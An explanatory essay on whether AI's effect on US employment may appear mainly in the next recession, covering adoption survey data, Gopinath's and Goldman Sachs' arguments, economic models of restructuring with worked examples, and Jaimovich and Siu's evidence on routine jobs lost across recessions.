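# Why AI's effect on total employment may not show until a recession

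## The claim and the terms it uses

Economists have argued for two centuries over whether machines reduce the number of jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because language models can now do part of the work of clerks, programmers, customer-service staff and many others. By late 2026 a large minority of American firms used AI and the economy was growing, yet studies had found little effect on total employment. One explanation is the *recession-timing hypothesis*, the claim that job losses from a new technology cluster in and just after recessions, even when firms adopt it gradually. According to this explanation, firms put off cutting jobs while business is good, so AI's effect will appear mainly in the next downturn.

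The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24% for those with fewer than 50. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, put adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, but at 32% after weighting each firm by its employment.

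Other measures run higher because they sample different firms and define use differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Comparisons over time also need care because the wording of the Census question has changed. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order required federal agencies to use.

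Output, meanwhile, is growing fast. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Corporate profits rose in both quarters. Output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

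Employment has grown much more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* implies a gain of about 74,000 jobs a month, and the next release lowered the figures for September and October by 78,000. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that this release also showed a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Economists offered different explanations, neither of which depends on AI. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country had nearly run out of people to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" market with little dynamism.

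Most firms surveyed report that AI has not changed their employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7% answered no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment over three years. The simplest explanation is that AI has replaced few workers so far, either because it cannot yet do enough of their work or because firms barely use it. The recession-timing hypothesis is a rival explanation that depends on a delay inside the firm.

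### From adopting AI to cutting jobs

An insurer with a claims department *adopts* AI when it buys licences for its clerks. It *reorganises* when it changes who does what, so that software reads every claim first and clerks handle only the disputed ones. It *cuts jobs* when it employs fewer clerks. Years can pass between these steps, and a firm may stop at any of them. If the software saves each of sixteen clerks half an hour a day, the total equals one clerk's eight-hour day, but the department still needs all sixteen clerks until it reorganises the work.

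Firms have adopted AI about as quickly as they expected to. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption had matched those plans by the end of June. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and the autumn figure was slightly higher, at 24.6%. Any delay in AI's effect on employment therefore probably comes after adoption.

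Much of the reorganising seems yet to happen. More than two thirds of executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, but average use is only an hour and a half a week. Individual workers seem to be ahead of their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot may save time without anyone redesigning the job.

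A recession could act at either of the later steps. It could push an insurer that has already reorganised to dismiss the clerks it no longer needs, which is easy to believe. It could also push an insurer that has AI licences but has not reorganised to do so. This is harder to believe, because redesigning a department takes money and managers' time, and a firm in trouble is short of both.

Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. *Attrition* means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave, as when a receptionist retires and the employer doesn't hire another. It costs little and draws little attention, but it is slow.

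### Acceleration and unmasking

The hypothesis has two versions, which people who repeat it often run together.

*Acceleration* is the version in which a downturn causes firms to replace workers sooner than they otherwise would have. Suppose the insurer has reorganised and needs only 80 of its 100 clerks. Five leave each year and it hires no one in their place, so it would reach 80 after four years without dismissing anyone. A recession arrives after two years, when 90 clerks remain, and the insurer dismisses ten at once. It ends with 80 clerks either way, but the recession has brought ten departures forward by up to two years and turned them into layoffs.

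The insurer may have kept its surplus clerks because firing and rehiring are costly. Economists call keeping more workers than current output needs *labour hoarding*. A restaurant that keeps all its cooks through a quiet January is hoarding labour. This is a little hard to square with the hypothesis, because the restaurant keeps its surplus workers when trade is slack. For a recession to accelerate job losses, it has to be bad enough, or the surplus permanent enough, that keeping the workers costs more than letting them go.

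*Unmasking* is the version in which technology was already reducing demand for some workers, but a boom elsewhere offset the loss until the boom ended. For example, a city's insurers might cut 1,000 clerical jobs a year while its data-centre builders add 1,000, so total employment stays flat. When the building stops, total employment starts to fall, and people blame the recession for a clerical decline that began years earlier. This can happen even if no clerks became builders, because the two changes only have to cancel out in the total.

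A boom of roughly this kind may be under way. In November 2026 health care added 17,000 US jobs, manufacturing 13,000 and construction 8,000, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing. Building AI infrastructure could therefore be hiding some of the job losses AI causes, though monthly figures for whole industries are too broad to show whether it is.

The difference affects how far steady growth can protect workers. Under acceleration, avoiding a recession delays the losses and may prevent some of them, since a clerk close to retirement can leave before the employer abolishes the job. Under unmasking, the losses have already begun. A longer boom helps displaced workers find other work, but it does not bring back the clerical jobs.

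The two versions also predict different things before a recession. If unmasking is right, demand for the affected workers should already be weakening, in hiring, wages or hours, even while total employment holds up. If acceleration is right, their occupations may look healthy until the downturn arrives. That makes acceleration hard to test during an expansion, because the figures could look the same if AI had no effect on jobs. Both versions could be true at once, in different industries or even in the same firm.

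### Gopinath and Goldman Sachs

Gita Gopinath, then first deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applied the idea to AI in a May 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?* In good times, she argued, firms have the profits to invest in automation and still keep their workers, even as those workers add less value. In a downturn, firms let them go to cut costs. When demand returns, firms automate the work instead of rehiring. How far automation can replace people therefore "only becomes fully visible during or immediately after a downturn".

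In this mechanism, a recession speeds up job cuts, because a firm that could already manage with fewer people acts only when profits fall. The word "visible" suggests instead that the recession reveals an effect that has already happened. Her premise about good times fits 2026 well enough, since profits are still rising.

Gopinath drew her evidence from earlier automation. She said that after the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and western Europe had their most severe *jobless recovery*, a period after a recession in which output grows again while employment keeps falling or stays flat. She attributed this almost entirely to the loss of routine jobs. She also cited work by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on US employment across recessions, which she took to show that nearly 90% of automation-related job losses since the mid-1980s happened in the first year of a recession.

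The speech is weaker where it extends this argument to AI. Gopinath expected AI to threaten a wider range of jobs than earlier automation did, including skilled cognitive work, and put the share of jobs at risk of replacement at 30% in advanced economies, 20% in emerging markets and 18% in low-income countries. From this she inferred that job losses in a future downturn could be unprecedented. But a job can be at risk before an employer has reorganised it and is ready to abolish it, and the speech doesn't estimate how many firms have reached that point. She closed by saying that she was describing a risk, not making a prediction.

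Gopinath also argued in the speech that AI could deepen a recession, a claim that is easy to mistake for the recession-timing hypothesis. She warned that mass unemployment would lead to unpaid debts, and that AI systems used for trading and for managing supplies could fail together in unfamiliar conditions. The hypothesis requires only an ordinary recession, whatever its cause.

She repeated the argument in November 2024 at a business conference in New York. Confino (2024), in *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*, summarized it as a claim that AI will not replace workers widely until a recession strikes. She was more guarded, saying that policymakers should not take the present calm as proof that no "abrupt shift" will come. By March 2026 she had returned to Harvard as a professor, and her warning was stronger. In Harvard's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs,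 AI*, an account of a faculty panel, she called AI's threat to jobs "of a much bigger magnitude" than the automation that followed 2008, and said that a recession in a few years could bring far larger losses. Asked at the same panel whether the world economy would be in recession without the investment in AI, she said no.

David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, economists at Goldman Sachs, came to a similar view in a note on "jobless growth" dated 13 October 2025, which Lichtenberg (2025) quotes at length in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*. They expected most future growth in output to come from productivity, and little from the supply of workers, because the population is ageing and immigration has fallen. They added that the full consequences of AI for the labour market "might not become apparent until a recession hits". They reasoned that companies use recessions to restructure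 and lay off workers in less productive areas, especially after a productivity boom in which they may have hired too many people. They pointed to the recovery from the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed high and output rebounded before employment did.

This mechanism is broader than Gopinath's. A firm that overhired has more workers than it needs whether or not a machine can do their work, so some of the layoffs that Mericle and Mei describe would have nothing to do with AI. They were also less alarmed than Gopinath. They doubted that rapid technological progress would lead to very high unemployment, because innovation and higher spending create new kinds of work, though they allowed for some "transitional friction". They thought AI was already hurting the job prospects of young technology workers but that its overall effect remained limited. That view is closer to unmasking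 than to acceleration. The bank returned to the subject in October 2026.

### Terms for jobs, losses and measurement

Most of the evidence on earlier automation concerns *routine occupations*, jobs such as payroll clerk or bottling-machine operator that consist mostly of tasks that follow well-defined procedures. Many of these jobs paid middling wages, and their decline produced *job polarization*, the shift of employment from middle-wage routine jobs to high-wage and low-wage ones. A town that loses bank tellers and gains software engineers and care workers has polarized. If AI does reach skilled cognitive work, as Gopinath expects, the next job losses may fall on different people, and the evidence on routine jobs will be less reliable for predicting those losses.

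Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs usually sort occupations by *AI exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much they observe it doing. The score does not measure whether an employer has adopted AI. Roofers score low and translators score high, including translators whose employers have never bought an AI tool.

Job losses are *cyclical* if they reverse when demand returns, and *structural* if they do not, because the work is now done differently or not at all. A hotel that lays off cleaners in a slump and rehires them when guests return has made a cyclical cut. If it replaces its night receptionist with a check-in kiosk, the cut is structural. The two kinds of cut look the same in employment statistics until the recovery.

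Many studies estimate a technology's effect using *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. If employment falls by 6% among translators and by 2% among roofers, the estimated effect of AI on translators is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. The method assumes that without AI, employment in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage. A recession can easily make that assumption false, since building work often falls further than office work. Even a reliable estimate does not give AI's effect on total employment, because it only compares groups. If some translators became roofers, the gap between the two occupations would widen with no loss of jobs overall.

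## Economic models of why firms delay job cuts

Under acceleration, a firm keeps workers it could do without while it is making money, then pays to dismiss them once it isn't. Since the early 1990s, economists have built models in which it makes sense for a profit-seeking firm to delay this saving. They wanted to explain when car makers retool, or why employment recovered so slowly after recent American recessions, rather than the effects of AI. The general idea is older. The Philadelphia Fed's *Restructuring during recession* (1998) connects it to Joseph Schumpeter's phrase "creative destruction" and gives examples of what firms do in bad times, such as dropping low-productivity jobs and reorganising plants.

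The models below apply almost entirely to acceleration, because unmasking requires only that some employers hire while others shrink.

### The decision rule

Most of the models share one trade-off. Reorganising costs money now and saves money later, and part of the cost is the output a firm fails to produce while managers rearrange the work and staff learn new routines. The firm should reorganise when

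present value of savings > one-off costs + value of output lost during the change.

*Present value* means future savings, discounted because the firm has to wait for them. The last term varies most over the business cycle, because an hour of lost output costs the firm more when customers are waiting to buy it.

For example, a firm might be able to use AI to cut a team from ten people to seven, saving $180,000 a year after paying for the AI. The firm expects to redesign the work again after two years, so it counts only two years of savings, or $360,000 without discounting. Severance for the three people would cost $90,000, and the team would lose a quarter of its output during the six-month change.

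In a boom the team earns $2.4 million a year, or $1.2 million in six months. Losing a quarter of that costs $300,000, which brings the total cost to $390,000. That is $30,000 more than the savings, so the firm waits. In a slump the AI is no better or cheaper, but the team earns only $1.2 million a year. The lost output falls to $150,000 and the total cost to $240,000, so the firm gains $120,000 by acting.

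The firm breaks even on reorganising the team when the team's sales fall to $2.16 million. A drop of only 10% is enough because the team was already nearly worth reorganising. If AI saved the firm only $100,000 a year, sales would have to fall by 63%, to $880,000. A mild recession therefore leads only firms that were already close to reorganising to do so, and its effect on jobs depends on how many such firms there are, which the models do not estimate.

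The example may understate the effect of a slump. If sales halve because orders fall, a team built to produce $2.4 million of work has half its time free. The firm could then do without a quarter of the team's capacity for six months and lose no sales, so its only cost would be severance.

The rule assumes that a firm makes the change in one large step. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives a reason why this may be true. Automating one task changes the return from automating another, so firms may adopt a package of tools together. If a firm could make the change gradually, one step per quiet week, it would have much less reason to wait for a recession.

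### Reorganising when there is less to produce

Russell Cooper and John Haltiwanger modelled a version of this trade-off for machinery in *The Aggregate Implications of Machine Replacement* (1993). In their model, a machine becomes less productive as it ages, but replacing it interrupts production. The best time to replace it is when the lost output is worth least. Their main case was American car plants, which shut for retooling in the summer. A producer with a sufficiently old machine will replace it even in good times, so a boom delays replacement but does not prevent it. The model does not imply permanent job losses, because workers sent home during a refit return unless the new machine requires fewer workers.

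In 1991, Robert Hall proposed more broadly that recessions are partly periods of reorganisation. When the return from producing goods is low, people spend more time reorganising how they will produce later. Measured output falls partly because the statistics do not count this reorganisation as investment.

Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul showed in *Virtues of Bad Times* (1998) that when a firm makes a productivity improvement depends on whether doing so interrupts production. If the firm has to take people or machines away from production, it will make the improvement in a recession, when they have less to produce. If it mainly has to buy things, their price may fall little in a recession while the payoff shrinks with sales, so it will make the improvement in a boom.

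This distinction could determine whether the hypothesis applies to AI. In the example, $300,000 of the $390,000 is lost output. Suppose a contractor could reorganise the team over several weekends for $300,000, with no lost output. The total would still be $390,000, but it would be the same in a boom and a slump, so a recession would give the firm no new reason to reorganise. AI may disrupt work less than a new assembly line does. If so, a model based on car plants will exaggerate the effect of a recession.

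### Closing the least productive units

In *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (1994), Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour model adjustment across the whole economy rather than within a firm. In their model, each production unit, which might be a factory or a single job, uses the newest technology available when it was created. Older units are less productive, and the least productive barely cover their costs. When demand falls, these units become unprofitable and close. New units with better technology open later.

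For AI, this would mean that an insurer that never learned to use it fails in the recession, and a competitor that did learn takes on its customers with fewer staff. The failed insurer's jobs would disappear and no one would rehire for them, even if no manager redesigned a department during the slump.

The model also includes an effect that protects old jobs in a recession, which Caballero and Hammour call insulation. When demand falls, firms can open fewer new production units, which leaves more of the remaining demand for the old ones. If opening many units at once costs no more per unit than opening a few, the drop in openings absorbs the whole fall in demand and the old units survive. If it costs more, firms spread openings out and the recession destroys more old jobs. Caballero and Hammour thought insulation was incomplete, because job destruction in American manufacturing varied more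 over the business cycle than job creation did. But insulation could matter for AI if much of the threat to existing firms comes from start-ups, since a recession that cut funding for start-ups would protect those firms.

Later work accepts that recessions close weak firms but questions how much the economy benefits. Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari (2025), in *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions*, weigh the gain in average productivity against the loss of the closed firms' products. Workers may also fail to reach better firms. Equitable Growth's *Pulling up the “job ladder”* reports research by Kahn and McEntarfer showing that people who find jobs during recessions join firms that pay about 3% less on average than those they would have joined in a boom. A recession may therefore close the firms that lag behind on AI without moving their staff to the firms that use it well.

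### Waste that builds up during a boom

In *Organizational Dynamics Over the Business Cycle*, a paper in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Productivity, Labor, and the Business Cycle* (2005), Kathryn Koenders and Richard Rogerson tried to explain jobless recoveries by looking at decisions inside the firm. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012) later measured how much longer employment was taking to recover. Employment per head began to rise about four months after the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, but took 21 months after those that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009. Output began to rise at once after all six.

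In Koenders and Rogerson's model, firms start small and some of them grow. A growing firm switches to a large-scale production method, which takes less labour per unit of output but adds a fixed amount of unneeded labour, such as two departments doing the same job. The manager can either run production or try to remove this waste, and each unit of output takes more labour than usual during the attempt. If the attempt fails, the manager can try again in the next period.

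Suppose a firm needs *h(y)* workers to produce output *y*, plus *φ* more because of inefficiency. While the manager reorganises, it needs (1 + *η*)*h(y)* + *φ* workers, where *η* measures the harm done by distracting the manager from production. Reorganising therefore takes roughly *ηh(y)* extra workers, a number that grows with output. It saves *φ* workers in every later period, regardless of output. So the manager reorganises only when demand is below a certain threshold, and otherwise focuses on production.

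When demand stays above the threshold for longer, more firms grow large and remain wasteful, so there are more jobs to cut when demand falls. Koenders and Rogerson illustrate this with an economy in which a small firm employs 10 people, an efficient large firm 100 and a wasteful large firm 110. A firm trying to remove the waste has a 5% chance of succeeding each period. They compare recessions that start with 30%, 35% or 40% of firms wasteful. Demand recovers along the same path in all three cases, but employment keeps falling for longer when more firms start out wasteful.

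The delay depends on reorganisation being slow. If every attempt succeeded immediately, employment would drop sharply at the start of a recession and then rise as demand recovered. For AI, the model implies a long jobless recovery if firms take years to redesign work, but a deep fall in employment followed by an ordinary recovery if they can do it within weeks.

The model seems to require many layoffs, which is a weakness because Robert Shimer had found that slow job growth after 2001 came from weak hiring. Koenders and Rogerson reply that a firm may keep surplus workers because they know the business and the firm expects to need them as it grows. It would shrink through attrition and hire almost nobody. Reorganisation could then cause a jobless recovery even if layoffs stayed at normal levels.

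Fernando Alvarez, commenting in the same volume, rebuilt the model so that wages and interest rates respond to the recession. In his main case, a fall in demand that doesn't help predict demand in the next period has no effect on how much firms reorganise. Firms reorganise more only if low demand is likely to persist. Real recessions usually persist, so the result still holds for them, but a brief shock might not produce it.

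The model's main prediction is that employment grows more slowly in recoveries that follow long expansions. Koenders and Rogerson find support in the 1970 recovery, which also followed a long expansion and, in their view, was very similar to the two recoveries after 1990. It looks less similar in Jaimovich and Siu's figures, where employment took six months to start rising in 1970, compared with 17 months after the 1991 recession and 23 months after the 2001 recession. The two papers use different surveys and different methods of removing the trend, and Alvarez had warned that both choices could affect the result. He also thought the United States had had too few recessions to settle the question and suggested looking at other rich countries.

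This model includes no new technology. The waste in it comes from growth, so even a perfect fit with past recessions would not show that machines took the jobs. AI could still create the same kind of waste. Once software can do the work of three people in a team of ten, the team has three more people than it needs, and the firm can put off doing anything about it.

*Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (Berger, 2012) starts from a similar idea but focuses on which workers firms lay off. In its model, firms grow "fat" in booms, then lay off their least productive workers in recessions. They enter the recovery with a more productive workforce, so they can meet rising demand for a while without hiring. The model produces a jobless recovery of four quarters after the 2007–09 recession, about half the 23 months that Jaimovich and Siu measured.

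It also explains 55% of a second change in the American data, the fading of a pattern in which output per worker fell in recessions and rose in booms. Berger attributes the timing to unions losing power in the 1980s, which made it cheaper to fire people and easier to choose whom to fire. The pattern faded most in the states and industries where union coverage fell most, according to Berger as quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011). He called this evidence suggestive. If he is right, the models should fit the United States better than countries where firing has stayed expensive.

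Some economists dispute that recoveries became jobless. Galí, Smets and Wouters (2012), in *Slow Recoveries*, found no significant change in the relation between GDP and employment after recessions. They argue that the three most recent recoveries at the time had few new jobs because output grew slowly. If they are right, there is much less for a theory of restructuring to explain.

### An option to replace routine workers

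Zhang (2019), in *Labor-Technology Substitution*, treats a firm's routine workers as a financial option, because the firm can replace them with machines but doesn't have to. Switching to machines interrupts production, so the best time to do it is when the firm's productivity is low. A firm that was very productive during the boom will have put off the switch and will still have routine workers it can replace when the recession arrives.

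In the doctoral dissertation on which the article is based, *Essay on labor-technology substitution and asset pricing*, Zhang distinguishes this *switching option* from a *growth option*, such as the right to build another factory. The switching option adds value by cutting costs rather than by increasing output, as a growth option does, so it is useful in bad times. In the worked example, reorganising would lose the firm $30,000 in the boom but gain it $120,000 in the slump, offsetting part of the damage from lower sales. Zhang reasons that shares in firms with many routine workers should therefore be less sensitive to recessions.

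In the model, firms cut jobs when they have a large share of routine workers and their productivity has fallen. Firms with high cash flow keep their routine workers for longer, because an interruption would cost them more. Zhang's data on American firms broadly fit these predictions.

Treating the decision as an option also adds a reason to wait that the simple rule leaves out, which is that AI may improve. Suppose the firm in the example expects better AI to raise the annual saving to $200,000 next year. If it acts now, in the slump, it gains $120,000. If it waits a year and the slump continues, it gains $160,000, again counting two years of savings from the date of the change. If it waits and the boom returns, it gains only $10,000. It should therefore act now only if it puts the chance of recovery within the year above about 27%. A recession is a good time to reorganise partly because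 it will end, which gives the firm a reason to act before the recovery. Improving technology weakens that pressure by increasing what the firm can gain from waiting.

Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-run pain, long-run gain*, model the same trade-off in a whole economy already moving towards a technology that requires more skilled workers. Firms adopt the technology mostly in downturns, when they give up less by doing so. Workers also train mostly in downturns, since a clerk who goes back to college gives up less pay when jobs are scarce. Because more workers and firms are adjusting and fewer are producing, the recession is deeper but the transition is faster.

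In this model, the economy would have adopted the technology anyway, so the recession accelerates adoption more than it changes the eventual outcome. Employers do hire again, but they want workers with the new skills, so whether displaced clerks find work depends on how many of them retrained.

### Labour hoarding

Despite the reasons above for cutting jobs in a slump, a firm may keep its workers as long as it expects orders to return. This is called labour hoarding.

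Planning to use AI after a slump can give a firm less reason to hoard labor during it, even if AI is not yet doing any of the work. Suppose that keeping an idle worker for six months costs $40,000, severance costs $30,000, and finding and training a replacement costs $20,000. Dismissing and replacing the worker would cost $50,000, so the firm keeps the worker. But if the firm plans to use AI for the job when orders return, it will not need a replacement. Dismissal then costs only $30,000, so the firm dismisses the worker. A long slump also makes dismissal more likely, because the total cost of keeping an idle worker rises every month.

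How much American firms still hoard labour is uncertain. Galí and van Rens (2008) try to explain why the pattern in productivity that Berger studied faded, and why employment became more volatile relative to output. They attribute both changes to easier hiring. In their account, employers got better at judging in advance whether a worker would suit a job, so fewer matches failed and firms had less need to keep staff through a slump. A firm cuts more people in a recession because it can easily find others later. These cuts are cyclical, whereas those in Berger's model reduce the firm's need to hire in the recovery.

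Managers may also keep surplus workers for reasons that have little to do with hiring costs. Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of firing aversion* (2016), which credits economist Bryan Caplan with the idea, suggests that employers avoid firing people because it demoralises those who stay, and because some bosses are squeamish about dismissing people they like. A recession may reduce the harm to morale by giving the boss a reason that the remaining staff will accept. If so, firms could delay cuts during a boom even when reorganising would cause no disruption.

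### Reasons a firm might not wait for a recession

The worked example also shows how easily the argument can fail. In the boom, the firm waits because two years of savings, at $180,000 a year, come to less than $390,000. If the annual saving rises above $195,000, the firm reorganises while sales are at their peak. If the $180,000 is $240,000 in pay minus $60,000 for AI, the firm stops waiting once the price of AI falls by more than a quarter.

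In the slump, the firm acts once the annual saving passes $120,000. A recession therefore affects this team only if it arrives while the saving is between $120,000 and $195,000. If the saving grows by 10% a year, the team spends about five years in that range, and a recession has a good chance of arriving during that period. If it grows by 50% a year, the team passes through in about 14 months. A large stock of postponed cuts can therefore build up across the economy when improvement is slow, but the stock stays small when improvement is fast, because firms keep making cuts without a recession.

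This may be the most serious theoretical objection in the case of AI, and it also arises in a model without a business cycle. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) compare the cost of a person and of an AI system for each task in an organisation, including the risk of errors and legal trouble. A firm replaces the person once the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower, and they show that the workforce can then change abruptly. A sudden fall in employment would therefore not by itself be evidence that a recession had triggered it. Their model leaves out macroeconomic responses, so it cannot show what a recession would add.

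Rising pay, like cheaper AI, can give firms more reason to cut jobs during a boom. Koenders and Rogerson acknowledge that if wages rise in booms, so does the saving from employing fewer people. In the example, a 10% pay rise lifts the annual saving to $204,000, enough for the firm to act in the boom. They add that interest rates may have the opposite effect. If rates are higher in booms, future savings are worth less then, so firms have more reason to put off reorganising.

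The example also assumes that AI saves the same amount however much the team sells, but much of the saving may depend on the volume of work. A tool that saves ten minutes on each insurance claim saves half as much when there are half as many claims. If the saving in the example halved in the slump, it would be $90,000 a year, or $180,000 over two years. That is less than the $240,000 cost, so the firm would wait in the slump as well as in the boom. If it expected sales to recover after one year, the two-year saving would be $270,000 and it would act. So when savings depend on volume, the firm acts in a recession only if the recession is deep enough to lower the cost of disruption and short enough for the savings to recover in time.

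Attrition gives firms a way to cut jobs without a recession. If three team members leave at about the right time, the firm pays no severance. The cost of the cuts in the boom falls to $300,000, less than the $360,000 in savings, so the firm goes ahead. A team that loses one person a year would need three years to get down to seven. But somebody is always leaving a large company, which can reorganise each team when vacancies appear. The job losses would then be spread out over the expansion and show up mainly in hiring. Attrition is less useful in a recession because people are slower to quit when other jobs are scarce. A firm that was relying on it may then turn to layoffs, like the insurer with surplus clerks.

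Tight credit can stop a firm from reorganising even when the decision rule favours it. In the slump the team's reorganisation is worth $120,000, but the firm must first cover $240,000 in severance and lost revenue, with sales already down by half. If banks will not lend, it may dismiss people just to save cash, leave the work organised as before and rehire when customers return. The recession would then cause cyclical job losses and delay the structural ones. Tight credit also complicates Zhang's prediction, because low cash flow gives a firm more reason to replace its routine workers but less money to do it with. The firms most likely to act are therefore those with weak sales and large cash reserves.

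The mechanisms therefore differ in their predictions about timing, rehiring and the kind of firm that cuts:

| Mechanism | When cuts come | Rehiring in the recovery | Which firms cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper reorganisation (Hall; Cooper and Haltiwanger; Aghion and Saint-Paul) | When sales are low, if lost output is the main cost | Full, unless the new method needs fewer people | Firms with old methods and idle capacity |
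| Closing weak units (Caballero and Hammour) | During the recession | None at closed units; new firms hire later | The least productive firms |
| Postponed efficiency drives (Koenders and Rogerson) | From the recession into the recovery, especially after a long boom | Delayed while firms are still reorganising | Firms that grew large in the boom |
| Shedding the least productive workers (Berger) | Quickly, in the recession | Delayed by about a year | Firms that grew "fat" in the boom |
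| Option to replace routine workers (Zhang) | When a firm's productivity falls | Little in routine jobs | Firms with many routine workers and low cash flow |
| Faster transition (Kopytov and colleagues) | Throughout, but faster in downturns | Mostly in more skilled jobs | Firms that have yet to adopt the technology |
| Labour hoarding | Late in a long slump, or not at all in a short one | Little needed, since firms kept their staff | Firms that can rehire easily or do not expect to need the workers |
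| Attrition | Gradually, including in booms | None for the abolished posts | Firms with high staff turnover |
| Tight credit | Structural cuts wait until lending recovers | Full after cuts made only to save cash | Firms with cash in reserve make structural cuts first |

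## US employment by occupation across recessions

If firms postpone job cuts until a slump, jobs that machines can do should disappear mostly in recessions and not come back afterwards. The best-known evidence of this comes from Jaimovich and Siu, who published the final version of their paper in 2020. They asked whether American routine jobs had disappeared gradually or in bursts.

### Routine jobs from 1967 to 2017

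Jaimovich and Siu used data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households, from July 1967 to December 2017. They sorted occupations by whether the work is mainly mental or physical, and by whether it follows set procedures. Secretaries, bank tellers and travel agents do routine mental work, while machine operators, mechanics and meat processors do routine physical work. The paper treats all routine jobs as one group. The non-routine jobs range from physician and programmer to janitor and home care aide.

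The grouping is coarse because it counts all sales and office support jobs as routine. It also counts programmers and financial analysts as non-routine, though AI can now do some of their work.

Jaimovich and Siu divided employment in each group by the population aged 16 and over. Routine employment per head was fairly stable until the late 1980s. It fell by about 25% (29 log points) between its peak in 1990 and the end of 2017. *Jobless Recoveries* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2015) reports that about one adult in three had a routine job in the mid-1980s, and one in four by 2015.

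Routine employment per head fell in three steps. It dropped by 3.5% from its 1990 peak to the end of the recession in March 1991, and by another 1.8% over the next two years. After a small rebound, it stayed roughly flat for the rest of the decade. It fell by 6.2% in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, then levelled off again. It fell by 11.8% in the 2007–09 recession and by a further 2.3% in the two years after. At the end of 2017 it was still 3.9% below its level in June 2009, when the recession ended.

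Jaimovich and Siu calculate that 88% of the fall since 1990 came in windows running from six months before each recession began to six months after it ended. Those windows add up to 70 months, about 21% of the period, so a steady decline would have put only about that share of the loss inside them. The 88% figure was 92% in the first version of the paper, titled "The Trend is the Cycle".

Gopinath placed these losses in the first year of a recession and attributed them to automation, which goes further than the paper does. The paper's windows last 20 months for the two shorter recessions and 30 months for the longest, and the 88% figure includes routine jobs lost for any reason.

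Recessions also destroyed routine jobs before 1990. In the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975, routine jobs made up nearly all of the net loss in employment per head. In the one that ended in 1982, the loss of routine jobs exceeded the net loss because non-routine employment grew. But routine employment began to recover within seven months of the end of each of these recessions.

| Recession ending in | Routine jobs' share of net job loss | Routine employment per head afterwards | Months until total employment per head began to rise |
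|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | Recovering within 7 months | 6 |
| 1975 | 97% | Recovering within 7 months | 4 |
| 1982 | 145% | Recovering within 7 months | 2 |
| 1991 | 89% | Down 1.8% after two years | 17 |
| 2001 | 91% | Down 2.8% after two years | 23 |
| 2009 | 94% | Down 2.3% after two years | 23 |

### How much the 88% figure proves

Even if a large share of routine job losses occurs in recessions, the recessions may not have caused firms to automate. Suppose technology removes 10 routine jobs from a country every year. In the fifth year, a recession removes another 50, all of which return the following year. Over ten years the country loses 100 routine jobs. The 60 lost in the recession year equal 60% of that total, even though the recession did not change the pace of automation.

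The share can also mislead about which recessions do lasting damage. If the 50 jobs never come back, the country loses 150 jobs over the decade, but the recession year's share of that loss falls to 40%.

| What happens to 1,000 routine jobs | Years 1–4 | Year 5 (recession) | Years 6–10 | Share of the decade's loss in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline, quick rebound | Down 10 a year | Down 60 | Up 40 in year 6, then down 10 a year | 60% |
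| Steady decline, slow rebound | Down 10 a year | Down 60 | Flat | 60% |
| Steady decline, no rebound | Down 10 a year | Down 60 | Down 10 a year | 40% |
| Firms cut only in the recession | Flat | Down 100 | Flat | 100% |

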